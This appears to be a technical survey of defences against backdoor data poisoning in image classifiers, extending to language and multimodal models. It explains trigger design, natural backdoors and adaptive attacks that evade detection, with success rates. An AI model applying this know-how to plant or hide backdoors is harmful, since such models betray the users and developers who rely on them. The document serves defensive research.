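Li and colleagues didn't test CTRL, the frequency attack in the table above, against DBD, but in the PGRL paper's tests it succeeded more than 89% of the time. At a poisoning rate of 5%, DBD flagged only 30% of the poisoned images, fewer than flagging a random half of the data would have caught. This is probably because the poisoned images have correct labels and lie close to the target class, so their losses are low and DBD classifies them as credible.

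The same closeness also causes problems for other defences. When allowed to wrongly flag at most 0.5% of clean images, SCAn, which looks for statistical anomalies in representations, detected 97% of triggered images in a supervised patch attack but 28% in CTRL. Li, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, explain that supervised networks tend to learn the backdoor and the ordinary task separately, while contrastive learning intertwines them, so defences designed for supervised attacks are often inadequate. Kuniyilh and Machacy (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*, still describe contrastive learning as susceptible to poisoning.

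### Filtering by density during contrastive learning

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *DIFT*, respond by looking for poisoned images while contrastive learning is under way. They observe that the representations of poisoned images are packed unusually close together, presumably because they share the trigger. Their defence, density-based identification and fine-tuning, requires ten trusted images per class, which it calls anchors. After each epoch, it:

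1. finds the distance from every image's representation to its k-th nearest neighbour, and picks out the images for which this distance is smallest;
2. calculates each candidate's average distance to the anchors of every class, and keeps the candidates that are far from all of them;
3. compares the remaining candidates with those from earlier epochs and keeps only the ones that recur.

The anchor check is necessary because some clean images, such as near-identical photographs, may also lie close together. When the list of candidates stops changing, DIFT extends it to other images with similar representations. This catches poisoned images that the stricter steps missed at the edge of the cluster.

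Removing the poisoned images at this point doesn't undo what the network has already learned from them. DIFT therefore fine-tunes the network on the suspects alone with a loss that spreads them out:

loss = −(average distance between pairs of suspects) + λ × (average squared length of their representations)

The second term stops the representations from growing without limit. Training then continues on the remaining images.

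On CIFAR-10 with SimCLR and 1% poison, DIFT reduced CTRL's attack success from 99.0% to 2.0%, while clean accuracy fell from 87.4% to 87.0%. Clustering the representations after training, removing suspected poison and retraining left attack success at 47.4%. Also pruning suspicious parts of the network reduced it to 13.1%. Without its fine-tuning step, DIFT left attack success at 86.4%, so finding the poison is not enough. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, DIFT reduced attack success from 49.1% to 5.3% but also lowered clean accuracy from 50.2% to 45.9%.

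DIFT finds CTRL's images far from every class, whereas Li and colleagues found them entangled with the target class. Trigger strength may explain the difference. Li and colleagues poisoned the data at a strength of 50 and used 100 only to activate the backdoor, while Zhu and colleagues report a strength of 100 for the attack. Li and colleagues also found that entanglement rises with trigger strength up to a point, then falls back to zero as the trigger dominates the representation. Poisoned images with a weaker trigger might therefore lie closer to the anchors and be harder for DIFT to identify.

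DIFT also protects only the representations. Zhu and colleagues assume that the attacker can't alter the data used to train the classifier, but in DBD the images and labels both come from the same poisoned dataset. DIFT could replace DBD's self-supervised stage if ten trusted images per class were available, though the later stages would still have to handle any false labels.

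## Correcting suspicious neurons during training: NONE

DBD and its successors separate trustworthy labels from suspect ones. In 2022, Wang and colleagues proposed NONE, which identifies suspect neurons as well as suspect images and resets those neurons during training. They wanted a defence that doesn't depend on how fast a network learns the backdoor, because slowly learned poison can evade ABL.

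NONE is based on Wang and colleagues' argument that the neurons carrying a backdoor separate triggered inputs from clean ones with a hyperplane, which runs through the input regions of every affected class. A hyperplane is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and the equivalent flat surface in higher dimensions.

### A backdoor in two dimensions

Suppose a network receives only two numbers for each image. One of them, b, runs from −2 for an obvious truck to 2 for an obvious bird. The other, p, is the strength of the patch, from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully visible). The network has one hidden neuron, h, with the activation function ReLU, which passes on positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into 0:

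h = max(0, p − 0.5)

score = b + 10h

The network answers "bird" if the score is above 0 and "truck" otherwise.

| Image | b | p | h | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean truck | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | Truck |
| Clean bird | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Bird |
| Truck with a faint patch | −2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −1 | Truck |
| Truck with a full patch | −2 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | Bird |

The neuron switches on along the line p = 0.5, whatever the value of b. Above that line, the line b + 10p = 5 separates the two answers, and every image with a full patch lies on the "bird" side. If the network also had to recognise frogs and cats, the same neuron could push them to "bird" too.

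ReLU makes this possible because it is piecewise linear, meaning its graph consists of straight pieces. Once h is active, strengthening the patch by 0.1 adds 1 to the score of any image. Recognising real birds usually takes many neurons that switch on at different points, and the boundary can bend at each of those points.

### From one neuron to a deep network

The layers of a deep network combine into one linear formula plus a constant if all the neurons involved stay on the same straight piece of ReLU. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, make the hyperplane claim for networks where the attack succeeds nearly 100% of the time. They argue that a trigger gives the backdoor neurons very large inputs, well away from the bend in ReLU.

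This argument is not a complete proof. Every ReLU network is piecewise linear on clean images too, so the claim that triggered images share a single linear piece needs its own proof. Zhang and colleagues support that claim partly with their own measurements. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) lists their analysis among works that give no bound on attack success.

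The measurements are fairly convincing for some attacks. In each layer, Zhang and colleagues picked the 3% of neurons that contributed most on poisoned images. They added random noise to these neurons' inputs and scored how well a linear formula predicted the change in output, with 1 being a perfect fit. The table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Linearity after 10 epochs | Linearity after 100 epochs |
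|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| BadNets | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Blended | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| WaNet | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Wave pattern | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Composite | 0.72 | 0.68 |

The WaNet scores are for attacks in which the attacker runs the training. When Zhang and colleagues used the distortion only to poison the data, linearity was 0.93 to 0.95. The composite attack relies on ordinary image features, which probably explains why its neurons behave less like a simple switch.

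### Detecting and resetting neurons

Further training on clean images may leave a learned backdoor intact. Zhang and colleagues trained a network for 10 epochs on CIFAR-10 poisoned with BadNets, then for another 100 on clean images alone. The attack still succeeded 100% of the time. They argue this is because the gradients of the backdoor and clean tasks are nearly orthogonal, so clean training hardly changes the weights that hold the backdoor.

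NONE changes those weights directly. It identifies neurons that seem to carry a backdoor from their activations on the training images. In the two-dimensional example, h would stand out because it outputs 0.5 for the 2,500 patched images and 0 for the other 47,500. NONE then resets the weights of these neurons, which breaks the hyperplane, and treats the images that activated them as suspect. Training resumes, and the cycle repeats.

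The two corrections have to go together. After a reset, the patched truck scores −2 again and the network classifies it as a truck. If training still treated the image as an ordinary example of a bird, its loss would be high and gradient descent would soon rebuild the rule. Unlike a pruned neuron, which is removed for good, a reset neuron can still learn something useful.

Backdoor neurons are easiest to detect when they respond to little except the trigger, and whether they do depends on how the network was trained. *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020) varied settings such as the learning rate, batch size and initial weights, and found backdoored networks whose backdoor neurons also responded to clean inputs. A pruning defence that had worked against a sunglasses trigger failed against the same attack in these networks. Defences may also mistake a harmless neuron that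 responds only to a rare kind of bird for a backdoor neuron, since their activations may look similar.

Zhang and colleagues trained networks in which the patch changed the label of only one chosen class. Linearity stayed at 0.95 or above, but the angle between the clean and backdoor gradients fell from about 79 degrees to about 50. The backdoor neurons in such networks may be just as easy to detect but harder to reset without harming clean accuracy, because the backdoor and the clean task share more of them.

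### Natural backdoors

Some backdoors appear in networks trained entirely on clean data, without anyone planting them. A small fixed pattern makes such a network assign most images to one class. An attacker who has a copy of the network can search for this pattern by gradient descent, adjusting the pixels of a patch to make the target class more likely while a penalty keeps the patch small. The same trigger works on many images, unlike most adversarial examples, which alter one particular image.

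In *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2024) found 315 natural backdoors in 54 clean pretrained models, with at least one in every model. A patch covering 0.9% of the image made a VGG16 network from the official PyTorch website classify 93.82% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images as the target class. Adding the word "tomatoes" made a film-review classifier misclassify 90% of the test texts.

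The total of 315 depends on a broad definition of a trigger. Composite triggers replace half of the image with part of another, so their average success rate of 99.95% on CIFAR-10 networks is unsurprising, as Tao and colleagues acknowledge. Patch triggers are better evidence and averaged 88.31% across 20 networks. WaNet-style distortions reached only 31.50%.

The main cause seems to be the dataset. Tao and colleagues trained three networks, each on a random 80% of the training data, and searched each one for a patch trigger. The triggers all consisted mainly of blue pixels, and they worked on the other two networks 80.9% to 96.3% of the time. Tao and colleagues suspect that networks trained on similar data learn the same misleading low-level features. Changing the batch size or the optimiser weakened some triggers but did not eliminate them.

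Every label is correct, and the features behind the trigger are spread over ordinary images, so a defence that only sorts examples has nothing to find. On such data, ABL would still isolate 500 images and unlearn their correct labels, and DBD would still ignore half of the labels. The experiment with random subsets suggests that discarding a fifth of the images at random would make little difference.

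In principle, NONE has a better chance because it can act on a neuron even when no training image is poisoned. But the natural trigger must still work through neurons that NONE's test can detect. This may often not be the case, because Tao and colleagues found that natural triggers exploit features the network also uses for normal classification. In their experiments, pruning neurons that were inactive on clean images removed hardly any natural backdoors.

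Model hardening, which retrains a network on images carrying newly generated triggers, worked better. In one CIFAR-10 network, hardening against patches reduced their success rate from 94.99% to 26.93% and lowered clean accuracy from 93.07% to 91.04%. Composite triggers still succeeded 100% of the time.

### Results on planted and natural backdoors

Wang and colleagues tested NONE on five datasets, including CIFAR-10 and a set of traffic signs. They report that NONE made planted backdoor attacks succeed 54.83 times less often on average than with no defence. The average success rate with no defence was 93.34%, which implies a rate of about 1.7% with NONE. They measured 68.60% for ABL.

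NONE was much less effective against natural backdoors. It reduced attack success by a factor of only 1.75 on average. The individual figures need some caution because one VGG16 result is 37.49% in one table and 31.49% in another.

Wang and colleagues also compared NONE with decoupled training on six attacks. The BadNets results were:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| NONE | 93.62% | 1.07% |
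| Decoupled training | 91.24% | 1.25% |

Both defences stopped this attack, and the difference in attack success is too small to matter. NONE's clean accuracy was 2.38 percentage points higher. Part of that gap may come from the experimental setup, since Huang and colleagues reported 92.41% clean accuracy for their own method against BadNets on CIFAR-10.

NONE performed poorly against large triggers and an adaptive attack. Based on the hyperplane analysis, one possible reason for the weakness against large triggers is that they can affect many of the features the network uses for clean images, so the backdoor may not be confined to a few neurons with distinctive activations.

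### Other activation functions and transformers

A backdoor doesn't need a flat surface if the activation function is curved. Suppose the neuron in the two-dimensional example squares the patch strength instead of applying ReLU:

score = b + 5p²

A clean truck still scores −2 and a fully patched one still scores 3, but the boundary is now the parabola b = −5p². A defence that tests specifically for flat boundaries might miss this backdoor, though one that tests for unusual activations might still detect it.

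Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analyse a neuron of this kind mathematically. Its output is:

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c

where u is the direction in the input that the neuron responds to. If u is at right angles to the trigger, training sets β to zero and the classifier is linear. If u lines up with the trigger, training produces a curved trigger detector.

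The curved detector lets the attacker use a fainter trigger than the linear classifier does. Let π be the poisoned share of one class and α the trigger strength needed for a given success rate. For small π, α grows in proportion to π^(−1/2) with the linear classifier but only π^(−1/4) with the curved detector. An attacker who poisons one hundredth as many examples therefore needs a trigger ten times stronger with the linear classifier but only about 3.2 times stronger with the curved detector. Seddik and Seddik conclude that security audits based on linear models can underestimate how vulnerable a network is.

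Their main analysis assumes that u already points in the best direction for detecting the trigger. When they trained u as well, its overlap with the trigger reached 60% to 95% of the maximum. A single quadratic neuron is also much simpler than a modern network, so the result shows that curved backdoors are possible but not how common they are.

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, differ from ReLU networks in two ways. Many use GELU, a smooth activation function that nearly matches ReLU for large positive or negative inputs. For example, it turns 3 into about 2.996 and −3 into about −0.004. If triggers produce large inputs, as Zhang and colleagues argue, GELU neurons could still behave almost linearly. Attention layers are a bigger obstacle because they multiply parts of a representation by weights calculated from the same input. A transformer therefore isn't piecewise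 linear even if all its activation functions are.

Wang and colleagues tried NONE with activation functions other than ReLU but left language tasks to future work. Zhang and colleagues also examined two alternatives to ReLU, but all their networks were convolutional, the standard design for images before transformers.

Tao and colleagues trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and found natural backdoors in it. For one pair of classes, the transformer's trigger succeeded 80.40% of the time and a ResNet-50's succeeded 72.40% of the time. Triggers found on the ResNet-50 rarely worked on the transformer. The transformer's trigger resembled features of the target class, while the ResNet-50's looked like random pixels. The transformer may have relied on more meaningful features, but this experiment doesn't show whether a hyperplane was involved. For language models, *Backdoor Attribution* (2025)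 describes the internal workings of backdoors as still little explored.

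## Training a second network to absorb the backdoor

NONE looks for the backdoor inside the network that the defender wants to keep. Another group of defences lets a second network, or a small branch added to the first, learn the backdoor, and uses this auxiliary model to keep the backdoor out of the main one. The auxiliary model can be heavily backdoored because the defender discards it afterwards.

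Most of these defences rely on the same observation as ABL, that networks usually learn a rule like "patch means bird" sooner than they learn to recognise birds. A network may therefore classify patched trucks as birds even if it has trained for only a few epochs or is too small to recognise birds well. *Learning from Distinction* (2024), for example, builds its defence around a low-capacity model.

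### A clean network trained against a backdoored one

In *Backdoor Defense via Deconfounded Representation Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe poisoning in terms of cause and effect. The attacker both adds the patch to an image and chooses its label, so the patch and label are correlated regardless of what the image shows. Statisticians call such a common cause a confounder. The standard correction averages over the confounder's possible values, but to use it a defender would need to know which images are poisoned. The paper's causality-inspired backdoor defence (CBD) instead tries to separate the influence of the patch from that of the image's content in the networks' representations.

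CBD first trains an ordinary network on the poisoned data for about five epochs, then freezes it. By then its loss on the poisoned images is almost zero, while it is still learning the clean ones. CBD then trains a second network, the one the defender keeps, to minimise:

β I(Z; X) − I(Z; Y) + I(Z; R)

Here X is the image, Y is its label, Z is the new network's representation and R is the frozen network's representation. I stands for mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another and is zero if they are independent.

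The term I(Z; X) discourages the new network from keeping unnecessary detail about the image. It is hard to calculate, so Zhang and colleagues replace it with an upper bound. They treat the representation as normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviations σ, which gives:

I(Z; X) ≤ average of [½‖μ‖² + ½ Σ(σ² − log σ² − 1)]

If σ is a positive constant, training can only change the first part, so the term becomes a penalty on the representation's squared length. Zhang and colleagues set σ to zero, which strictly speaking makes the bound infinite, so the penalty is probably best understood as ordinary regularisation.

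The term −I(Z; Y) rewards a representation that predicts the label, and in practice becomes cross-entropy. CBD gives each image a weight in this loss:

weight = frozen network's loss / (frozen network's loss + new network's loss)

Suppose the new network starts with a loss of 2.3 on every image, and the frozen network has a loss of 0.01 on a patched truck and 1.2 on a clean frog. The truck gets a weight of 0.004 and the frog 0.34, so the frog counts about 80 times as much. This protection weakens if the new network begins to learn the patch. As its loss on the truck falls to 0.01, the truck's weight rises to 0.5.

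The last term, I(Z; R), pushes the new network's representation to be independent of the backdoored one. CBD trains a small third network, the discriminator, on pairs of representations. Some pairs come from the same image, and others come from two images chosen at random from the batch. The discriminator learns to tell the two kinds of pair apart, while the new network learns to make them indistinguishable.

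If both networks represented the patch, both representations of a patched truck would show it. If representations were instead paired at random, with 5% of the data poisoned, one that showed the patch would be paired with another that did only about 5% of the time. The new network can remove this difference by ignoring the patch. But the frozen network may also have learned some genuine features, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that making the two representations independent could then deprive the new network of useful information.

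Zhang and colleagues tested CBD on CIFAR-10, traffic signs and a subset of ImageNet, with 10% of the data poisoned. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the average success of six attacks from 99.65% to 1.60%, while clean accuracy rose from 85.14% to 87.00%. Average attack success was 1.82% on traffic signs and 0.91% on the ImageNet subset. With CBD in place, WaNet was the most successful attack on CIFAR-10, at 4.24%, and a clean-label attack that adds a wave pattern reached 5.41% on traffic signs. They suspect that the first network has more trouble learning these triggers, which leaves the second with less to avoid.

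CBD kept the success rates of the four attacks tested between 1.47% and 8.75% even with half of CIFAR-10 poisoned. It also reportedly resisted an adaptive attack that adds noise to poisoned images to make networks learn them more slowly.

### HARVEY and the deliberately backdoored network

In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhao and Wressnegger present HARVEY, which uses a backdoored reference network only to sort the training images. ASD sorts them with a network that learns the clean task. That network may have a high loss on a clean image of an unusual bird as well as on a poisoned image of a truck with a trigger patch. Learning the backdoor is much easier than learning the clean task.

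*Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022) had already argued for a similar change of approach. It proposes training a network to enforce and magnify a chosen sign of poisoning, because such signs may not appear on their own and an attacker may deliberately suppress them.

HARVEY works as follows:

1. It trains an ordinary network for 20 epochs and marks the half of the images with the lowest losses as suspects. If these 25,000 images included all 2,500 patched ones in the running example, the suspects would be 10% poisoned instead of 5%.
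2. It starts a new reference network and trains it on the suspects for ten epochs, using ABL's isolation loss with a threshold of 0.01. It then spends one epoch unlearning the other images, but only those whose labels the network still predicts.
3. It uses the reference network to divide the whole dataset again, and keeps the lower-loss half of the new suspects for the next round. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for 20 rounds in total.
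4. It recovers clean images from the final suspects.
5. It trains a new network normally on all the images judged clean.

HARVEY divides the images using only one part of DBD's symmetric cross-entropy, the term A × (1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the labelled class. This term ranges from 0 to A, so a cut-off of A/2 always corresponds to a probability of 50%. Ordinary cross-entropy has no upper limit and so no obvious cut-off. When Zhao and Wressnegger used it instead, clean accuracy fell by 3.5 to 9.5 percentage points in four tests, because HARVEY discarded too many clean images.

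The fourth step is necessary because the last reference network is so biased towards "bird" that real birds also have low losses. The reference network from the first round still separates real birds from patched trucks, so HARVEY uses it to recover the real birds.

Zhao and Wressnegger tested HARVEY against six attacks on CIFAR-10, traffic signs and Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 small photographs in 200 classes. They poisoned 10% of the data in most tests. The highest attack success rate was 1.83%, and average clean accuracy never fell by more than 0.8 percentage points. In the BadNets test with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, HARVEY found all 5,000 poisoned images but also discarded about 4,000 clean ones, yet clean accuracy fell only from 93.80% to 93.34%.

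Without the unlearning step, clean accuracy in the same test was 86.69%, and WaNet's success rate rose from 1.22% to 8.14%. HARVEY is also sensitive to some settings. It multiplies the unlearning loss by 0.01, and values of 0.015 or more reduced clean accuracy or made the sorting ineffective. Raising the isolation threshold from 0.01 to 0.02 made it missort images from the input-aware attack. A defender who doesn't know the trigger might not notice such a failure.

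Zhao and Wressnegger also designed an attack on HARVEY that fills part of the dataset with copies of one clean image. These copies are easy to learn, so the reference network might learn them instead of the poison. Attack success stayed at or below 2.57%, but clean accuracy fell to between 88.1% and 92.3%. The attack doesn't make the poison itself harder to learn, and one that did could be a more serious test.

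### Replaceable parts and honeypots

An auxiliary model can also be part of the main network. Zhu and colleagues describe Trap and Replace, a 2022 method, as drawing the backdoor into a network's classification head and then replacing that head with one fine-tuned on clean images. The defender therefore needs some clean data.

*Setting the Trap* (2023) developed a related defence for pretrained language models. During fine-tuning, a module called a honeypot learns the backdoor from the model's shallow layers, while a separate part of the training discourages the deeper layers from learning it. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) explains that this lets the rest of the network focus on its original task.

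A backdoor is easier to isolate in a pretrained model, but Zhu and colleagues designed Trapping and Removing (TR) to also work when training starts from random weights. TR adds a short decoy branch that runs from the input directly to the classifier.

The shortcut for WRN-16-1, a small image network, has only two convolutional blocks. Each includes an attention map that emphasises the most informative parts of the image. In a picture of a truck with a backdoor patch added, that would ideally be the patch. In a preliminary experiment on CIFAR-10, the shortcut learned the backdoor faster than the main branch but was worse at recognising clean images.

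At the start of training, poisoned images produced gradients of similar size at the outputs of both branches. Within six epochs, the gradients at the shortcut's output were more than 20 times larger than those at the main branch's for BadNets, and more than 1,000 times larger for two clean-label attacks. The ratio stayed close to 1 for clean images. However, the main branch eventually learns the backdoor too unless something prevents it, so deleting the shortcut after ordinary training isn't enough to remove it.

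### Entropy weights and separation losses

During training, the two branches make separate predictions, which TR combines:

prediction = w × (main branch) + (1 − w) × (shortcut)

w = main entropy / (main entropy + shortcut entropy)

Entropy measures a branch's uncertainty. It is zero if the branch gives one class a probability of 100%, and about 2.3 if it gives each of ten classes 10%. The less certain branch therefore gets more weight.

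This may seem the wrong way round. Suppose the shortcut gives "bird" a probability of 99% for a patched truck, while the main branch is completely undecided. The main branch then gets about 97% of the weight, so training pushes it to learn the false label. Zhu and colleagues chose this rule because the shortcut also learns some easy clean images early on, and the main branch needs a chance to learn those as well. Four extra losses stop it from learning the poison:

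- Feature separation penalises similarity between the two branches' representations of an image.
- Prediction separation rewards the branches for making different predictions.
- Guidance compares each branch's representation with the other branch's average for the same label in the previous epoch, and penalises similarity.
- Retention keeps the shortcut's representation close to its own average from the previous epoch, so that it doesn't lose the backdoor.

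TR applies these losses after the first epoch. The main branch gradually becomes confident that a patched truck is not a bird. Its entropy falls below the shortcut's, and the shortcut then contributes most of the prediction for that image. For most clean images, the separation losses push the shortcut towards confident wrong answers, so its entropy falls below the main branch's and the main branch contributes most of the prediction.

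The direction of the entropy rule mattered less than using changing weights. In a BadNets test, TR reached 89.8% clean accuracy, and reversing the rule lowered this to 88.8%, with attack success still at zero. Fixed equal weights gave only 82.2% clean accuracy. Giving the main branch a fixed weight of 0.9 raised clean accuracy to 88.7%, but the attack succeeded 92.3% of the time.

Removing any one of the four losses made the defence fail against at least two of the five attacks on CIFAR-10. The table gives attack success rates.

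| Version | BadNets | Blended | WaNet | Input-aware | Wave pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra losses | 99.91% | 98.46% | 92.92% | 85.86% | 76.80% |
| Without feature separation | 0.00% | 0.00% | 82.81% | 65.13% | 73.37% |
| Without prediction separation | 96.84% | 97.72% | 92.04% | 83.24% | 75.82% |
| Without guidance | 99.69% | 0.00% | 83.64% | 66.72% | 0.00% |
| Without retention | 0.00% | 0.00% | 83.84% | 83.67% | 80.94% |
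| All four losses | 0.00% | 0.01% | 1.33% | 1.06% | 0.00% |

TR's success also depended on the shortcut's size. With one or three blocks instead of two, TR still stopped BadNets and Blended, but WaNet succeeded more than 80% of the time and the input-aware attack at least 65%. A shortcut that is too small can't learn these triggers reliably, while one that is too large becomes so confident that the entropy rule keeps sending poisoned images to the main branch.

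Zhu and colleagues suggest adjusting the basic design when new attacks appear, which assumes that the defender would notice when the defence fails. Their rule for choosing the second network's size, one block for each time the main network halves the image's resolution, did work on several other convolutional networks.

With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, TR cut the average success rate of ten attacks from 94.54% to 0.44%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.50% to 93.44%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, average attack success over five attacks fell from 96.18% to 0.01%. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained transformer on the full ImageNet dataset with 10% BadNets poison, TR reduced attack success from 97.27% to 0.08%.

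Zhu and colleagues also compared TR with an image version of the 2023 honeypot by fine-tuning a pretrained VGG-16 network on poisoned CIFAR-10. With the honeypot, attack success was 8.81% for a white square trigger and 10.81% for a black line, compared with 0.01% and 0.14% for TR. They attribute the difference to the honeypot's shallow layers, which remain in the finished network and can still influence its predictions.

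TR's main branch can misclassify triggered images even when the attack success rate is low. On one poisoned training image, it assigned nearly all the probability to a class that was neither the attacker's target nor the true class. The separation losses reward any prediction that disagrees with the shortcut, including a wrong one. Robust accuracy would show how common this is, but Zhu and colleagues report only clean accuracy and attack success.

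Three adaptive attacks also failed against TR. The first made the poison slower to learn, the second suppressed its learning in the shortcut, and the third made the features of poisoned images resemble those of clean ones. Their success rates were 0%, 0.01% and 1.90%, respectively. As in the adaptive tests of DBD and ASD, the triggers probably transferred poorly to the defender's network.

### A backdoor planted by the defender

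A defender can also leave the attacker's backdoor in the network and override it. In *Mitigating Backdoor Attack by Injecting Proactive Defensive Backdoor*, Wei, Zha and Wu (2024) propose doing this with a second backdoor that only the defender controls. Their method, PDB, doesn't require the network to learn poisoned samples quickly or the defender to identify any of them.

The defender sets aside some trusted images, equal in number to 10% of the training set in the main experiments, and adds a large patch to each. The patch uses a pixel value of 2, whereas ordinary image pixels range from 0 to 1, so an attacker can't put the same patch in a normal image. The defender also moves each label on by one:

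new label = (old label + 1) mod number of classes

On CIFAR-10, "truck" is the last of the ten classes and becomes "airplane", the first. The network then trains on the original poisoned dataset and the defender's images together:

total loss = loss on the training set + λ₁ × loss on the defender's images + λ₂ × loss on noisy copies of them

When the model is in use, the defender adds the defensive patch to every input and shifts the predicted class back by one. The network should classify a truck image with both patches as "airplane", which the defender converts to "truck". If the attacker's patch determined the prediction instead, the network would output "bird", which the defender would convert to "automobile", so the attacker still wouldn't get the intended label.

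The training set contains few or no images with both patches, so the network doesn't learn directly which one should determine its output. PDB instead makes the defensive backdoor stronger. In the running example, it would show each of 5,000 trusted images five times per epoch, giving 25,000 presentations, ten times the number of poisoned images. The noisy copies reinforce the rule further.

Wei and colleagues tested seven attacks on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the data poisoned. PDB reduced average attack success from 95.03% to 0.71% and clean accuracy from 92.89% to 91.36%. On Tiny ImageNet with a transformer, it reduced the average success of six attacks from 99.60% to almost zero. It also kept the success of three attacks on CIFAR-10 below 2% at poisoning rates from 1% to 40%.

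PDB's protection disappears if someone runs the network without the defensive patch. A company that used PDB and published the network's weights would be publishing a backdoored model unless every user applied the patch and reversed the labels. With CBD, HARVEY or TR, the final network works on its own.

PDB's effect on clean accuracy may also depend on the network. Zhu and colleagues tested it against ten attacks on CIFAR-10 and measured an average clean accuracy of 91.16% with PreActResNet-18, which Wei and colleagues also used, but only 81.70% with ResNet-18. Average attack success rates were low, at 1.60% and 1.50% respectively.

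### When clean features are easy to learn

CBD, HARVEY and TR all need the trigger to be easier to learn than the clean task. Traffic signs are a hard case because their simple, standard designs are also easy to learn. Suppose CBD's first network has a loss of 0.05 on both a clean stop sign and a poisoned sign after five epochs. If the second network starts with a loss of 2 on each, both signs get the same weight of 0.024. The independence term also discourages the second network from using the genuine features that the first has learned.

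Zhao and Wressnegger found that CBD failed in some tests on traffic signs. The Blended attack succeeded 97.19% of the time with WRN-16-1, and the input-aware attack succeeded 99.36% with ResNet-18. Average clean accuracy with ResNet-18 fell from 97.25% to 79.26%. They attribute CBD's failure against Blended to the lack of a clear contrast between a clean and a poisoned model on such an easy dataset.

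But Zhang and colleagues had measured a success rate of only 0.90% for the Blended attack on traffic signs with the same network. Both groups used clean accuracy to choose the length of CBD's first stage, though in different ways, and Zhao and Wressnegger describe this setting as sensitive to the attack. A few extra epochs could let the first network learn the signs as well as the trigger.

HARVEY kept the success rate of all attacks on traffic signs below 1%. Its repeated rounds probably help because the first split only has to put somewhat more poison among the suspected samples than among the rest, and later rounds can enlarge that difference. CBD, by contrast, freezes its first network after one short training run.

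The trigger can also be hard to learn. Zhu and colleagues' versions of WaNet and the input-aware attack include some correctly labelled images with a trigger, much like the cover samples in Qi and colleagues' adaptive attacks. This may explain why TR needs all its losses and a shortcut of the right size against WaNet and the input-aware attack.

TR can also reduce clean accuracy when little of the data is poisoned. When Zhu and colleagues poisoned only 1% of CIFAR-10 with BadNets or Blended, attack success stayed low, but the shortcut also learned some easy clean features, and clean accuracy was lower than at higher poisoning rates.

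The loss of accuracy may fall mainly on one class. A network trained with TR on poisoned CIFAR-10 had 84.4% accuracy on airplanes, the target class, compared with 90.8% for a network trained on clean data. No other class lost more than 2.8 percentage points. The shortcut strongly associates the trigger with "airplane", so it may also have absorbed some genuine airplane features.

### Training data without poison

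If the dataset is clean, the auxiliary model has no backdoor to learn and may learn easy clean images instead. The table compares clean accuracy on unpoisoned data. All the CIFAR-10 results use WRN-16-1, as does the original CBD result on traffic signs. The other traffic-sign results use ResNet-18. The PDB figures and the CBD retest come from Zhu and colleagues.

| Defence | CIFAR-10: ordinary training | CIFAR-10: with defence | Traffic signs: ordinary training | Traffic signs: with defence |
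|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBD, original test | 89.14% | 88.95% | 97.74% | 96.54% |
| CBD, retest | 91.19% | 84.51% | 99.33% | 75.45% |
| HARVEY | 89.42% | 88.52% | 98.10% | 97.38% |
| TR | 91.19% | 90.37% | 99.33% | 98.90% |
| PDB | 91.19% | 82.60% | 99.33% | 92.91% |

HARVEY and TR lost less than one percentage point in every case. HARVEY's final network trains normally on the remaining images, and any easy images HARVEY discards are probably similar to many others. TR's entropy weights let the main branch learn what the shortcut has already learned.

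CBD has no comparable way to recover those features, and its independence term keeps pushing the second network away from them. That may explain its large loss on traffic signs in the retest, although the original test found a loss of only 1.2 percentage points. PDB's losses must have a different cause, because it has no auxiliary model. Its network has to learn a second set of labels from far fewer images, and in use a patch covers part of every input.

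## Regularised fine-tuning of language and multimodal models

The classifiers in the previous sections choose one label from a fixed list. A generative language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its training loss adds up the cross-entropy at every position:

loss = −Σₜ log P(token t | all earlier tokens)

An attacker can teach the model almost any backdoor behaviour, such as insulting the user, refusing harmless requests or inserting a line of code into a program. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* describes the possible target behaviours as essentially unbounded.

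Class-by-class screening is difficult with free text. Spectral signatures compares a truck image that has a trigger patch and the false label "bird" with the other images labelled "bird", but responses to different instructions share no label, so there is no obvious group in which to look for outliers. A defender might still group poisoned responses that all contain the same insult, but when the backdoor makes the model comply with harmful requests, each poisoned response is different.

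Language models also usually start from pretrained weights, and ABL's results on such models suggested that this can make training loss an unreliable way to identify poisoned examples. The four defences below work without identifying them.

### Two views of the same image

Multimodal models take an image and a question as input and reply in text. *A Patch-based Cross-view Regularized Framework for Backdoor Defense* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds three penalties to the fine-tuning of such models. In its experiments, the attacker puts a trigger in 5% of the training images to try to make the model include the word "banana" in its answer.

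For every training image, the defence creates a second view by masking, shuffling or adding noise to one randomly placed region, which covers 1% to 5% of the image. The question stays the same. A photograph of a dog should still get a caption about a dog, perhaps in slightly different words. Fang and colleagues expect a triggered image to get almost exactly the same response in both views, and they treat this sameness as a sign of a backdoor. The loss is:

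total loss = task loss + λ₁ × feature gap + λ₂ × output similarity + λ₃ × entropy shortfall

- The feature gap is the average squared distance between the two views' representations in a middle layer.
- The output similarity is the average cosine similarity between the probabilities that the model gives to each possible next token in the two views.
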